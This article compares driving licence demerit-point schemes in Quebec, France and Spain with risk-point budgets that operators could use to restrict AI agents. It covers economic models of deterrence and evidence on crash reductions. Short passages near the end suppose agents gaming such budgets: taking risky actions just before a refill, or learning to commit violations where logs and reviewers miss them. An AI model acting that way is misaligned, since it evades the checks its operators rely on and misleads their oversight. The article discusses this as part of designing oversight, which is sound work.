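# Driving licence demerit points as a model for AI agent risk budgets

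## How driving licence points work and what an agent budget would copy

Under a demerit point scheme, the licensing authority adds points to a driver's record for each proven traffic offence, with more points for more serious offences, and removes them after a set time. A driver who collects too many points within that time loses the licence for some months. The scheme is mainly aimed at drivers who repeatedly commit small offences, none serious enough on its own to justify a ban. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012), in *Driving licenses based on points systems*, counted 44 countries with such a scheme.

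Some designers of AI agents want similar accounts. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing files or paying bills. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it. Most of these actions carry little risk individually, and an operator who had to approve each one would gain little from using an agent. But small risks add up over thousands of actions. Under a risk-point budget, the operator adds risk points to the agent's total in proportion to the assessed risk of what it does. When the total reaches a limit, the agent loses some of its freedom to act. For example, it may need a person's approval before each further payment.

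Driving schemes and agent budgets often differ in what they count. Drivers get points after an offence is proved in court or they admit it by paying the fine. Many agent budgets deduct in advance for actions that the rules permit, based on the harm those actions might do, so an agent can use up its budget without having done anything wrong. An operator can deduct for violations instead, or for both, but the evidence from driving applies mainly to violations.

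### The parts of a scheme

The tariff is the published list of how many points each offence carries. In Quebec, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec (SAAQ), a public body, manages driving licences and insures residents against road injuries. The SAAQ's *Offences and Demerit Points* sets 1 point for exceeding the speed limit by 11 to 20 km/h, 3 for running a red light, 5 for using a phone at the wheel, 9 for passing a school bus while its lights are flashing and 12 for racing.

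Authorities usually describe such numbers as a ranking by seriousness. Micas (1972), in *The Point System for Driver License Administration*, a report for Virginia's highway research council, objected that they rarely explain what "seriousness" means. It could mean the probability of an accident, the probability of another offence, or the gravity of an accident if one happens. These definitions can lead to different point values. Quebec gives 3 points both for an unfastened seat belt, which mostly affects how badly a crash injures the wearer, and for running a red light, which affects whether a crash happens.

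An offence doesn't affect a driver's points until the authorities detect and prove it. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a double selection, because a camera or a police officer must first record the violation and a conviction must follow. Officers may give a warning instead of a ticket. In Quebec, according to SAAQ's *Demerit Points*, paying the fine counts as a conviction, and the courts have up to 30 days to report it. The process is slower in France, where drivers lose their points several months after the offence, once they have paid the fine, exhausted their appeals or received a judgment, according to *La sécurité routière en France* (2024) by ONISR, the national road safety observatory. A computer fault in late 2023 lengthened the delay, and by the middle of 2024 the authorities had withdrawn 2 million points for offences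 dating from the year before. A driver's total therefore leaves out undetected offences and runs some months behind the driver's conduct.

Quebec adds points to a record that starts at zero, while France gives each experienced driver 12 points and deducts from them. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño treat the two methods as equivalent and find that the choice mostly follows cultural ties, with English-speaking countries usually adding points and France, Italy and Spain deducting them. The arithmetic is the same either way, though the word "budget" suggests deduction.

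Points count towards a sanction only for a limited time, which in Quebec is two years from the date of conviction. Drivers aged 25 or over lose their licence at 15 points, and the limits are lower for younger and newly licensed drivers. At 7 points, SAAQ writes to tell the driver how many points are on the record, how long they will stay there and how many more would lead to losing the licence.

A driver who reaches the threshold has their licence suspended. Quebec calls this revocation because it cancels the licence and the driver has to obtain a new one. The leaflet version of SAAQ's *Demerit Points* gives the length as three months for a total of 15 to 29 points, six months for 30 to 44 and twelve months for 45 or more. A driver who has already served a penalty in the previous two years gets a longer one. Anyone who drives during the revocation risks a fine of 600 to 2,000 dollars and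 the loss of the vehicle for 30 days. To get a new licence, the driver must wait out the period and then pass a knowledge test, with at least 28 days between attempts.

### One driver in Quebec

Pinquet and colleagues studied the records of about 40,000 Quebec licence holders from 1983 to 1996. Just over half of all offences carried two points and most of the rest carried three, for an average of 2.4. At that rate, a driver would lose their licence after about six convictions within two years. The driver in the table is an imaginary 40-year-old who starts with a clean record.

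| Date of conviction | Offence | Points | Total | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | 25 km/h over the limit | 2 | 2 | – |
| 9 September 2024 | Running a red light | 3 | 5 | – |
| 20 January 2025 | Tailgating | 2 | 7 | Warning notice |
| 16 June 2025 | No seat belt | 3 | 10 | – |
| 3 November 2025 | Failing to yield to a pedestrian | 2 | 12 | – |
| 2 February 2026 | Running a stop sign | 3 | 15 | Revocation for three months |

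If SAAQ revokes the licence in mid-February, the driver can drive again in mid-May if they pass the knowledge test. Until then, a judge may grant a restricted licence to someone who has to drive for work, unless they have already lost a licence over points in the last two years. Pinquet and colleagues assume in their model that the returning driver starts again from zero points. However, a second revocation within two years would last at least six months.

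The two points from March 2024 expire on 12 March 2026. If the driver had contested the last ticket and the court had convicted in April, the total would have been 13 and the driver would have kept the licence. Because the window runs from conviction, a driver close to the threshold has a reason to fight a ticket even with a poor defence.

Few drivers come near this outcome. Those in the Quebec sample averaged 0.169 convictions a year, or about one every six years. Reaching the threshold takes six convictions in two years, so it removes only people who drive far worse or far more than average. The point total does not distinguish between these two groups because it does not account for distance driven.

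### Three ways of clearing points

In Quebec, the points for each offence expire together after two years, whatever the driver has done since. Pinquet and colleagues report that most American states that remove points do the same.

In Spain and France, a period without offences cancels all of a driver's point losses at once. PréventionBTP's *Article L223-6 du Code de la route* reproduces the French rule, which sets the period at two years from the payment of the last fine, or three years for some offences. French drivers who have lost a single point can get it back after six months without a new offence.

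The choice between expiry and reset matters most for drivers who offend rarely but regularly. A driver with a three-point conviction every 23 months would never hold more than 6 points under Quebec's expiry rule. If points were cleared only after 24 clean months, each conviction would restart the clock with a month to go, and the fifth, more than seven years after the first, would bring the total to 15. Under expiry, the total in effect measures how often a driver has offended lately, while a reset requires one unbroken stretch of good conduct and is much harsher on drivers who never quite manage it.

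A driver can also clear points by taking a course. The French town of Vauréal advertises one that restores up to 4 points and is open to each driver once a year. The objection is that drivers can buy their way out of the sanction. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that reckless drivers were taking several courses and carrying on as before.

France uses all these methods, so their scale is easy to compare. ONISR's *2024 Road traffic violations annual report* counts 7.8 million drivers who regained their full 12 points in 2024 through a clean period, 6.9 million who regained a single point after six months, and 302,853 who took a course to recover points. At 4 points each, the courses restored at most 1.2 million points, about a tenth of the 11.7 million that the authorities deducted that year. Also in 2024, 47,916 licences reached zero (ONISR,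 2026). Courses may well matter for the small group close to losing their licence, which is the group the deputy had in mind, but most French drivers who regain points do so by going without an offence for long enough.

### Offences too grave for points

Adding up points is a poor way to deal with serious offences such as leaving the scene of a fatal crash, so authorities can also ban drivers directly. In France, ONISR notes, the criminal courts usually suspend or cancel the licence for serious traffic offences and may bar the offender from reapplying, for example for five years after a hit-and-run. Quebec's *Regulation respecting demerit points* (2001) applies the same points to matching offences under federal law, except those under the Criminal Code, which can lead to revocation by themselves.

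Some offences fall under both systems. In Quebec, one conviction for exceeding the limit by 121 km/h is enough to lose a licence, because it carries 30 points or more, at least twice the threshold. The police do not have to wait for a conviction, which would come too late to get the driver off the road the same evening. SAAQ explains that a driver stopped for what the province classes as excessive speeding can lose the licence on the spot for 7 days, or for 30 days after a conviction of the same kind within the previous ten years. This immediate suspension needs less proof than a conviction and is much shorter than the licence loss that follows from points.

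### Origins and purposes

Point schemes grew out of the licence endorsements of the 1930s. Micas credits Connecticut with the first, in 1947, while Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño date it to 1957. Other American states soon followed. Drivers received a number of points for each conviction, a warning letter as their total rose, and a suspension at the limit, and these elements are still in use. Micas nevertheless advised Virginia against adopting a scheme, partly because research had not shown that points raised or lowered accident figures.

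New Zealand introduced points in 1967, Japan in 1968 and Germany in 1974. SAAQ dates Quebec's scheme to 1973, but Pinquet and colleagues date it to 1978 and link it to the province's new no-fault injury insurance. Britain followed in 1988, France in 1992, Italy in 2003 and Spain in 2006. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño attribute much of this spread to imitation, especially in Europe after the European Commission called in 2001 for road deaths to be halved within the decade. If they are right, the spread of points systems is weak evidence that they work.

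The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, lists deterrence, selection and correction as the aims of penalty point systems in *Combatting Speed through Penalty Point Systems* (2008), and Klipp (2013) lists the same aims in *The EU BestPoint project*. Deterrence means that the threat of a sanction changes behaviour, as when a driver with 12 points slows down to keep the licence. Selection means identifying repeat offenders and taking them off the road. Criminologists call the effect incapacitation, which is the prevention of harm by taking away the ability to act, whether or not the person would have behaved better. Correction means that a warning, a course or a test leads the driver to drive differently, and to keep doing so when no penalty is near.

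Fines also deter drivers, but Pinquet and colleagues argue that points are useful because fines can only be raised so far. Some offenders cannot pay a large fine, and the public finds it unfair if rich and reckless drivers can pay and carry on. Losing the licence takes away something that money does not replace, and it stops even drivers whom no fine would deter, at least if they respect the ban.

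The purposes also call for different steps before the threshold. The EU BestPoint project, which collected good practice for European authorities, recommended a warning letter, then an improvement course, then withdrawal of the licence, followed by a rehabilitation course. It considered a high chance of losing the licence, both real and perceived, a precondition for the whole arrangement.

How much of the driving evidence applies to agents depends on whether points work by deterrence, incapacitation or correction. Deterrence works only if whoever makes the choices knows about the threat and cares about it. Drivers do, but an agent may have no access to its own point total, or may see it and not act on it. The operator, who loses the agent's services, is perhaps more likely to respond. Incapacitation doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, because an agent without access to the payment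 system can't make payments as long as the block holds. Correction would fall to the operator or the developer, who can rewrite instructions, narrow permissions or retrain the model. If points reduced crashes because drivers feared losing their licences, that result may not carry over to agents, and a reduction that came from keeping dangerous drivers off the road is a better guide.

### From licence to agent budget

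Each part of a driving scheme has a plausible counterpart.

| Driving scheme | Agent budget | What the designer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | List of risk points per action or violation | Whether points stand for the probability of harm, its size or both |
| Detection and conviction | Action log, with a review afterwards or a risk estimate beforehand | Who judges, and how much proof a charge needs |
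| Window and expiry | Look-back period, with expiry or decay | Whether to count in days or in actions |
| Warning notice | Alert to the operator, the agent or both | Whether the agent should know its total |
| Threshold | Limit of the risk-point budget | How much total risk the operator accepts |
| Suspension | Human approval for every action, or a full stop | Which freedoms the agent loses |
| Restricted licence | Permission for a few essential tasks | Which tasks may continue |
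| Knowledge test | Evaluation before the agent regains its freedom | What counts as a pass |
| Direct ban | Forbidden actions and an immediate halt | Which actions no budget can buy |

Decay is the only entry without a close equivalent in driving licence systems. Under decay, a point gradually loses weight as it ages, so it might count in full today, half in a week and a quarter in two weeks. Quebec, France and Spain all remove points in steps instead. Decay would avoid sudden drops such as the one on 12 March 2026, when two points disappear overnight, but it is harder to explain to the person or system whose freedom depends on it.

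The two systems also work on different time scales. A licensing authority can take months to record points for an offence because drivers accumulate offences slowly. An agent may take more actions in an afternoon than an operator could review in a week, so points recorded months later would not restrain it. Detection is easier with agents, because an operator can log every tool call, whereas police and cameras see only a small share of what happens on the road. The harder task for the operator is judging which logged actions deserve points.

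Deducting points in advance for permitted actions requires the largest adjustment to the licence model. A driver's points are patchy evidence about the driver, whereas points for permitted actions mostly reflect the type of work. An agent that pays suppliers all day will use up its budget sooner than one that sorts mail, even if it makes no mistakes. A careful driver can keep a clean record while driving any distance, but an agent with this kind of budget can save points only by doing less or by choosing a safer method, such as leaving a draft for a person to send. The operator may want the agent to choose safer methods, but probably doesn't want it to put off useful work to save points.

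Clearing rules also work differently under advance charging. A reset after a clean period makes sense for violations, but an agent that uses up budget on every permitted risky step has no clean periods while it is working. Its budget has to refill through expiry, decay or a new daily allowance. In this respect, advance charging is less like the points record than the legal limit on a lorry driver's hours at the wheel, which restricts a lawful activity because the risk grows as the driver does more of it.

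Charging for risk in advance can stop an action that would exceed the budget before it does any harm, whereas licence points are added only after a violation. The operator must then rely on a good risk estimate instead of the proof that a licensing authority uses. An operator who wants both kinds of control would do well to keep separate totals, because they couldn't tell from a single total whether an agent had reached its limit through misconduct or a heavy workload.

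## What economic models predict about points, thresholds and expiry

A licensing authority cannot see how carefully people drive, only the offences that police and cameras record, so it has to influence the rest of their driving through the penalties for those offences. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one person chooses how much care to take and others who cannot observe the choice bear some of the consequences. Their models of point schemes predict how much care a driver will take when each conviction brings the loss of the licence closer.

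### Drivers who respond and drivers who don't

*Point-record driving licence and road safety* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2007) distinguishes normal drivers, who weigh the effort of driving carefully against the penalties they risk, from reckless drivers, who drive recklessly whatever the usual penalties are.

If the state could set fines at any level, fines alone could make normal drivers careful. A fine also only transfers money, whereas a suspension destroys the value of the trips the driver can no longer make. But fines have a practical limit, partly because many drivers avoid paying very high ones, as Pinquet and colleagues note. With such a limit, the best fine in Bourgeon and Picard's model is a flat one at the maximum. Points then give normal drivers another reason to drive carefully, and suspension takes reckless drivers off the road.

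Bourgeon and Picard also ask whether drivers should be able to redeem points. They treat redemption as a screening device, a rule that separates the two kinds of driver by their conduct. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose normal drivers have 0.15 convictions a year and reckless drivers have two. If points never lapsed, a normal driver would reach six convictions after 40 years on average, and the authority would suspend someone who had never been much of a danger. A normal driver has a 74 per cent chance of getting through two years without a conviction, and a reckless driver less than 2 per cent. A rule that wiped the record after two clean years would therefore clear the points of most normal drivers and hardly any reckless ones.

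By this reasoning, forgiveness is worthwhile when a clean period clearly distinguishes normal drivers from reckless ones and when suspending normal drivers does a lot of harm. But forgiveness weakens deterrence, since normal drivers worry less about a point that will soon expire. Its value also depends on how many offences the police detect. If they recorded only a tenth as many, the chances of two clean years would be 97 per cent for normal drivers and 67 per cent for reckless ones, so a clean record would be weak evidence of which type a driver was.

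### What a point costs the driver

Bourgeon and Picard allow only two levels of effort. Pinquet and colleagues use a continuous scale, which lets them ask how effort changes as points build up. In their basic model each conviction carries one point, the driver loses the licence at N points, and points never expire. The value of driving to someone with n points is

u_n = d_u/r − c*(u_n − u_(n+1))/r

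- u_n is the value today, in dollars, of all future driving to a person who holds n points.
- d_u is the benefit of driving, in dollars a year.
- r is the discount rate, which measures impatience. At 5 per cent, a benefit one year away counts for about 5 per cent less than the same benefit now.
- u_n − u_(n+1) is the loss from one more conviction.
- c* is the yearly cost of living under the scheme for a driver who chooses effort as well as possible.

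Writing Δ for the loss from one more conviction, the definition of c* is

c*(Δ) = the minimum, over all e ≥ 0, of e + λ(e)Δ

Here e is the driver's effort, measured by the yearly burden of slower trips and closer attention, and λ(e) is the expected number of convictions a year at that effort. Convictions fall as effort rises, but each further increase in effort prevents fewer of them. The driver chooses the effort that minimises e + λ(e)Δ, the sum of the burden of care and the expected yearly loss from convictions.

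The first equation describes a driver with n points over a short time. The driver gets d_u from driving, puts effort e into care, and at rate λ(e) drops from u_n to u_(n+1). For the value to be consistent over time, r × u_n must equal d_u − e − λ(e)(u_n − u_(n+1)). Choosing the best e and dividing by r gives the equation. Without a points scheme, driving would be worth d_u/r, so the scheme reduces the lifetime value of driving by c*/r.

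A driver who reaches N points does not drive for a period D and then starts again with a clean record. This gives the last equation needed to solve the system, u_N = u_0 × exp(−rD).

The model implies that small penalties may have no effect. Even the first bit of care takes effort, so it is worth taking only if Δ, the loss from the next conviction, exceeds −1/λ′(0), where λ′(0) is the rate at which that first bit reduces convictions. The model also implies that effort rises with the number of points held. A driver with more points is worse off, which by the first equation means a higher c*. Since c* increases with Δ, Δ must be larger too, and a larger loss justifies more effort.

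### A driver with three points to lose

In this example, driving is worth 10,000 dollars a year to the driver, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and three convictions lead to a one-year loss of the licence. The yearly conviction rate is λ(e) = exp(−e/1,000), where e is effort in dollars. The driver would therefore have one conviction a year with no effort, and the first 700 dollars of effort roughly halves that rate. The driver makes no effort if the loss from a conviction is below 1,000 dollars. Above that, the best conviction rate for the driver is 1,000 divided by the loss. Solving the equations together gives the following values.

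| Points held | Value of driving (dollars) | Loss from next conviction | Effort per year | Convictions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163,000 | 2,340 | 850 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 160,700 | 2,620 | 960 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 158,100 | 2,990 | 1,100 | 0.33 |
| 3 (suspended) | 155,100 | – | – | – |

Readers can check the top row by hand. Effort of 850 dollars plus an expected loss of about 1,000 dollars (0.43 × 2,340) comes to 1,850 dollars a year. Dividing that by 0.05 gives 37,000 dollars, the difference between 163,000 and the 200,000 that driving would be worth without the scheme.

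Most of the deterrence is present before a driver has any points. The scheme cuts convictions from 1 a year to 0.43 at zero points, and the next two points add comparatively little. Deterrence rises with the points total only because drivers discount the future. When points never expire, every conviction permanently brings suspension one step closer, and a driver who did not discount the future would mind each step equally and have 0.37 convictions a year at every total. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a driver has 0.48 convictions a year at zero points and 0.31 at two.

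The example also shows how fines and points reinforce each other. Quebec's average fine in the period Pinquet and colleagues studied was 130 dollars, which is too far below 1,000 dollars to change this driver's behaviour on its own. Added to the points, the fine lowers the conviction rate of a driver with a clean record from 0.43 to 0.41.

Several smaller penalties can produce a less regular pattern of incentives. From December 1992, Quebec also based part of the insurance premium on points, charging 50 dollars every two years for up to 3 points, 100 for 4 to 7 and 174 for 8 to 11. Pinquet and colleagues calculated that another offence just before renewal would add 2.32 dollars to the expected premium for a driver with no points, 47.65 for a driver with two and 3.43 for a driver with four. Most offences carry two or three points, which is enough to move a driver with two points into the next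 premium band but not a driver with four. If an operator restricted an agent in stages, the agent's incentive to avoid another violation would be similarly weak just after each stage took effect.

### How expiry changes the incentive

Real schemes let points lapse, and the method they use affects when drivers have the most reason to be careful. *A Review of Recent Theoretical and Empirical Analyses of Asymmetric Information* (Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet, 2012) analyses the main methods.

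Where a clean period cancels all points, as in Spain, a driver puts more effort into driving carefully with every month since the last offence. A new conviction would restart the clean period, so the driver has more to lose as the reset approaches. On the day of the reset, effort falls to its lowest level. A conviction shortly before that day can also make a driver less careful, because it wipes out the progress the driver was protecting.

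Under Quebec's rule, each offence expires on its own date, and a new conviction does not delay the expiry of older ones. As time passes, the driver's current position improves, and so does the position they would be in after another conviction. Dionne and colleagues expect the second to improve more, so that the gap between the two narrows and drivers put less effort into driving safely as their offences age.

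Their supporting argument concerns a driver who has three points, well short of the limit, the oldest of which expires tomorrow. A conviction today would leave this driver with four points for one day and three afterwards, almost the same outcome as for a driver who now has two. The three-point driver's effort on the last day must therefore match that of a two-point driver. If drivers with fewer points take less care, the three-point driver's effort must have fallen before then. They do not prove that it falls steadily, and they doubt that it does.

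The argument fails for a driver who is one conviction from the limit, because a suspension stays in force even if an old point expires the next day. If the imaginary Quebec driver had still held 12 points in March 2026, a three-point conviction on 11 March would have led to the loss of the licence. The same conviction on 13 March would not have, because two points expired in between. Such a driver can be expected to become more careful as the expiry date approaches and suddenly less careful afterwards.

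This effect can be large. If the driver in the worked example loses the licence for a year after two convictions within two years, the model gives a rate of 0.17 convictions a year just after the first conviction, 0.12 just before it expires and 0.46 the day after it expires. Gradual decay would not remove this jump altogether, because as long as the threshold is sharp, there is some moment when a further violation of a given size stops being enough to cross it.

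### When the threat works

These predictions hold only if drivers know their total, value the licence, look ahead and can control how often they offend.

How much drivers know about their points varies between countries. In the period that Pinquet and colleagues studied, SAAQ warned drivers who passed seven points but did not tell them when offences expired, so few could have timed their behaviour around expiry as the model predicts. Luxembourg tells drivers much more, according to the government's guide on Guichet.lu, *Points-based driving licence*. The officer must state how many points the driver will lose for an offence, a registered letter confirms each deduction, and drivers can look up their balance online. The government cites this information to justify refusing exceptions for people who need to drive for work, arguing that they had the chance to change their behaviour while they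 still had points left.

Drivers have little to lose from suspension if they would drive without a licence anyway or are about to give up driving. Those who give very little weight to the future will ignore a suspension that is still several convictions away. Drivers can choose not to speed, but they have less control over offences such as overlooking a sign.

Detection matters as much as the penalty. Vias, the Belgian road safety institute, reports that, according to the research literature, a points system works only if drivers always face a high chance of being caught. Vias judges that chance too low for most offences in Belgium. In the worked example, halving the chance of detection would lead a driver with a clean record to commit 80 per cent of the offences they would commit if they took no care at all, up from 43 per cent. But recorded convictions would fall slightly, from 0.43 to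 0.40 a year, so an authority that watched only convictions would see a small improvement while offences nearly doubled.

### Taking away the licence without changing the driver

Incapacitation doesn't require drivers to reason this way, but it does require a threshold that picks out the right people. The table shows a driver's chance of reaching six convictions, roughly Quebec's limit, in a given two-year period, assuming convictions occur independently at a constant rate. The last column gives the chance of reaching four.

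| Convictions per year | Six or more in two years | Four or more in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.169 (Quebec average) | 1.5 in a million | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 14% |
| 2 | 21% | 57% |
| 3 | 55% | 85% |

A driver with two convictions a year offends about 12 times as often as the average driver but is about 140,000 times as likely to reach six convictions. Counting repeated convictions magnifies differences in offending rates, so a threshold can select high-rate offenders even though a single conviction is weak evidence of a high rate.

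In a hypothetical population of a million drivers, 1 per cent have two convictions a year and the rest have 0.15, which gives an average close to Quebec's. Over two years, a limit of six convictions would suspend about 2,150 of the 10,000 high-rate drivers and, on average, fewer than one of the other 990,000. Lowering the limit to four would suspend about 5,700 high-rate drivers and about 260 of the others.

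The selection is very accurate, but it prevents few offences. A three-month suspension prevents half a conviction by a driver who has two a year. Suspending 2,150 such drivers would prevent about 1,100 of the whole population's 337,000 convictions over the two years, or 0.3 per cent. Longer suspensions would prevent more. But if a points scheme with short suspensions produced a large fall in offences, most of the fall would have to come from deterrence or correction.

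### Which assumptions hold for an agent

An agent that sees its balance meets the first condition. It must also prefer to keep its freedom to act, or want to finish tasks that require that freedom. Experiments would have to show whether current models respond to such penalties. An agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to save points for the next one. If the budget refills at midnight, unused points lose their value as midnight approaches, so the agent has a reason to take its riskiest actions late in the day.

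An agent that cannot see its balance may still be careful because it was instructed to be, but it cannot become more careful as points build up. The operator can, so in the equations d_u would stand for the value of the agent's work to the operator, and e for the cost of testing, supervision and narrower permissions. This version is close to the original model because operators can read a balance and plan ahead, and they dislike losing a useful service. It fails if the operator can replace a suspended agent with an identical copy that has a clean record, because the loss from a further violation is then close to zero.

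If a developer subtracts reward for each violation during training, the agent may commit fewer violations later, whether or not it knows its points total. This is closer to a flat fine than to a points scheme, because the penalty is the same at every total. To teach an agent to take more care near the threshold, the developer would have to show it the total during training and let suspensions cut off later reward.

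Because the function λ(e) counts convictions, drivers can lower it by watching for radar instead of driving more safely. Pinquet and colleagues suspect that some drivers near the limit do this. An agent trained to avoid recorded violations could likewise learn to commit them where the log or the reviewer would miss them.

If none of these routes leads to more care, the operator can still block the agent's access. The threshold calculation works as it does for drivers, but with actions instead of years. If an agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 actions and the limit is six violations, its chance of reaching the limit is 1.5 in a million over 3,380 actions and 21 per cent over 40,000. With a one-week window, a busy agent will therefore lose access while an equally reliable but less active one keeps it. Measuring the window in actions avoids this.

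The assumption that violations are independent is weaker for agents than for drivers. One misread instruction can produce the same violation on a hundred invoices within minutes, and copies of the same model can all make the same mistake. In Luxembourg, a driver can lose at most 6 of 12 points for several offences in quick succession, or 8 if one of them is grave. An agent's operator would want to stop a burst of violations at once, and could then count it as a single fault when deciding how long to restrict the agent.

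## What happened to crashes when countries introduced points

Most studies find that road deaths and injuries fell soon after countries introduced points, typically by a tenth to a fifth, but results differ on how long the improvement lasted. Researchers can compare crashes before and after a scheme's start date, but the effect of points is hard to isolate because governments tend to introduce them along with advertising and extra policing, and road deaths in much of Europe were already falling.

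### The worldwide average

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño combined 26 studies from 11 countries in a meta-analysis, which averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In each range below, the lower figure is calculated by letting the true effect differ between studies, and the higher one by assuming it is the same in all of them.

| Outcome | Studies | Estimates | Average fall |
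|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, deaths and injuries | 13 | 24 | 16–19% |
| Offences and risky driving | 8 | 18 | 27–32% |
| Hospital visits, admissions and surgery | 5 | 8 | 52–60% |

The other 20 of the 70 estimates are for how long the effect lasted, and they average about 16 months. The large fall in hospital cases comes from four Irish studies and one Italian one, and at least one of the Irish studies had very few patients.

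The averages come from this formula:

Y = exp(Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the logarithm of the i-th estimate, and wᵢ is its weight. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño appear to have used the logarithm of the percentage reduction. Their average logarithm for crashes and casualties is 2.757, and exp(2.757) is 15.75, the percentage they report. Similarly, their average logarithm for duration is 2.766, which converts to 15.9 months. A standard meta-analysis would instead use the logarithm of a ratio, such as 0.85 for a 15 per cent fall in deaths. A study that found no change would then have a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and would count like any other.

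Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a study that found no reduction, or an increase, could not enter the average. If three equally precise studies found falls of 20, 20 and 0 per cent, the standard method would give 14 per cent, while this method would drop the third study and give 20. Among the remaining studies, the method errs the other way by pulling the average towards the smaller reductions. Falls of 5 and 45 per cent average 15 per cent by this method and 28 per cent by the standard one. The two errors may partly cancel out, but the published figures are not enough to tell. The 15 to 20 per cent in the paper's summary is best read as the typical size of a reduction in studies that found one.

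Some of the 26 studies do not measure the introduction of points. One from California achieved a 14.9 per cent improvement in predicting which drivers would crash, and this figure is listed among the results on driver behaviour. Unfavourable studies may also be missing. Two formal tests found no sign of this, but plots of the results were lopsided in a way that suggests it. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño also warn that researchers often leave disappointing road safety results unpublished.

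A newer review gives a similar figure for deaths. Alonso, Faus and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, used 25 results from 10 studies and found that points reduced harmful outcomes of all kinds by 21 per cent, deaths by 10 per cent and non-fatal injuries by 9 per cent. The review adds less new evidence than its date suggests, because by its own account it covers literature from 1991 to 2019, and seven of the ten studies behind the averages were already in the 2012 meta-analysis.

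One of the other three studies is an uncontrolled comparison in which Spanish road deaths fell by 62 per cent between 2005 and 2014. Another covers Brazil's 1998 traffic code, which raised fines as well as introducing points. Alonso and colleagues weight results by sample size, and the Brazilian study accounts for 47 per cent of the weight behind the overall figure of 21 per cent. The Aleatica Foundation in Mexico, where one of the four authors works, paid for the review under its social responsibility programme. The authors declare no conflict of interest.

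### Spain's falling death toll

Spain introduced points on 1 July 2006. According to Murcia Today's *Spain's points-based driving licence turns 20* (2026), the country had 4,442 road deaths in a year before the change and 1,785 in 2025, a fall of 60 per cent. Pere Navarro, the head of the traffic authority, estimates that points have saved about 10,000 lives.

Deaths also fell in the rest of Europe. Spain's Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática puts the Spanish rate at 128 deaths per million people in 2003, 25 per cent above the European average, and at 37 in 2024, 18 per cent below it. These figures imply that the average fell from about 102 to 45. If Spain's rate had fallen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 56, so roughly four-fifths of its improvement matches the European trend. Some of that trend may be due to points, since most European countries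 have them, but Spain's extra improvement also reflects better roads, more cameras and tougher criminal law.

To isolate the effect of points, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without them. *Impact of the demerit point system on road traffic accident mortality* (Pulido, Lardelli and colleagues, 2010) fitted a model to the 29,113 deaths between 2000 and 2007, allowing for trend, season and some earlier safety measures. It estimates that points prevented 618 deaths in the first 18 months, a reduction of 14.5 per cent, with a margin of error from 6 to 23 per cent. Two other papers used similar methods. *An econometric analysis of the effects of the penalty points system* (Castillo-Manzano, Castro-Nuño and Pedregal, 2010) found an average reduction of 12.6 per cent, and *The endurance of the effects of the penalty point system in Spain* (Izquierdo, Ramírez and colleagues,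 2011) found a reduction of between 11 and 14 per cent.

All three studies predict Spanish deaths from Spain's own past, so their estimates of the effect of points could include the effects of anything else that changed in mid-2006. In *Penalty-point system, deterrence and road safety*, Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas (2021) partly addressed this problem by looking at who had crashed and why. According to their 2018 working paper, they counted the drivers in each province who crashed outside towns each day while committing an offence that carries points, then looked for a sudden break on 1 July 2006 in an otherwise smooth trend.

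The number of these drivers fell by 13.8 per cent. The fall was about 12 per cent for those who stood to lose four points and 29 per cent for those who stood to lose eight, the most a driver can lose in a day. Crashes from causes that carry no points, such as a pedestrian's mistake or a sudden illness at the wheel, did not fall. There was also no similar drop when the analysis was repeated with a made-up starting date in 2008. Lighter traffic is an unlikely explanation because it would have reduced both kinds of crash. Publicity is harder to rule out, because the government had sent a letter about points to all 14 million drivers and advertised heavily in the preceding month.

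A simple before-and-after comparison of the same data can overstate the effect of points. Deaths in crashes that involved a points offence were 26 per cent lower in the two years after the change than in the two years before, but Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues attribute only a 16 per cent reduction to points (14 per cent in the 2021 version).

Another approach is to compare Spain with countries that had no points system. No single country's death rate had followed the same path as Spain's before 2006, so Martínez-Gabaldón, Méndez Martínez and Martínez-Pérez (2019), in *Estimating the Impact of the Penalty Point System on Road Fatalities*, built a "synthetic Spain" from a weighted average of several countries, with Belgium making up 73 per cent. Its death rate tracked Spain's closely until 2006. By 2007 Spain's actual rate was about 15 per cent lower, and the gap kept growing.

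The reported reduction of about 40 per cent in 2009 and 2010 is too high on the study's own figures. In 2010 Spain had 5.3 deaths per 100,000 people, and synthetic Spain, the estimate of Spain without points, had 7.5. The difference of 2.2 is 29 per cent of the deaths expected without points. It is 41 per cent only as a share of the deaths that actually happened.

Even the 29 per cent figure includes effects other than that of points. In December 2007 Spain made serious speeding, drink-driving and driving without a licence criminal offences, and Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues say that yearly data cannot separate the effect of this reform from that of points. Spain's deep recession after 2008 also reduced traffic, and a comparison based mostly on Belgium may not account for that.

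The benefit may not have reached everyone. Pulido, Molist and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of the Penalty Point System on road traffic accident mortality*, found no effect among Spanish men of high socioeconomic status. This is some evidence against the argument that points, unlike fines, deter the rich as much as the poor.

Navarro's figure of 10,000 lives saved amounts to 500 a year for 20 years. The estimate by Pulido, Lardelli and colleagues comes to about 400 a year at the start, as does the one by Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues. Far more people were dying on the roads then than today. At that rate, points would have saved about 800 lives if the effect had disappeared after two years.

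### Italy, the Czech Republic and Al Ain

Italy introduced points in July 2003. De Paola, Scoppa and Falcone tested whether crashes and deaths changed abruptly at that date, controlling for weather, police patrols, speed cameras, petrol prices and unemployment. According to Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues, their study found 9 per cent fewer crashes and 30 per cent fewer deaths.

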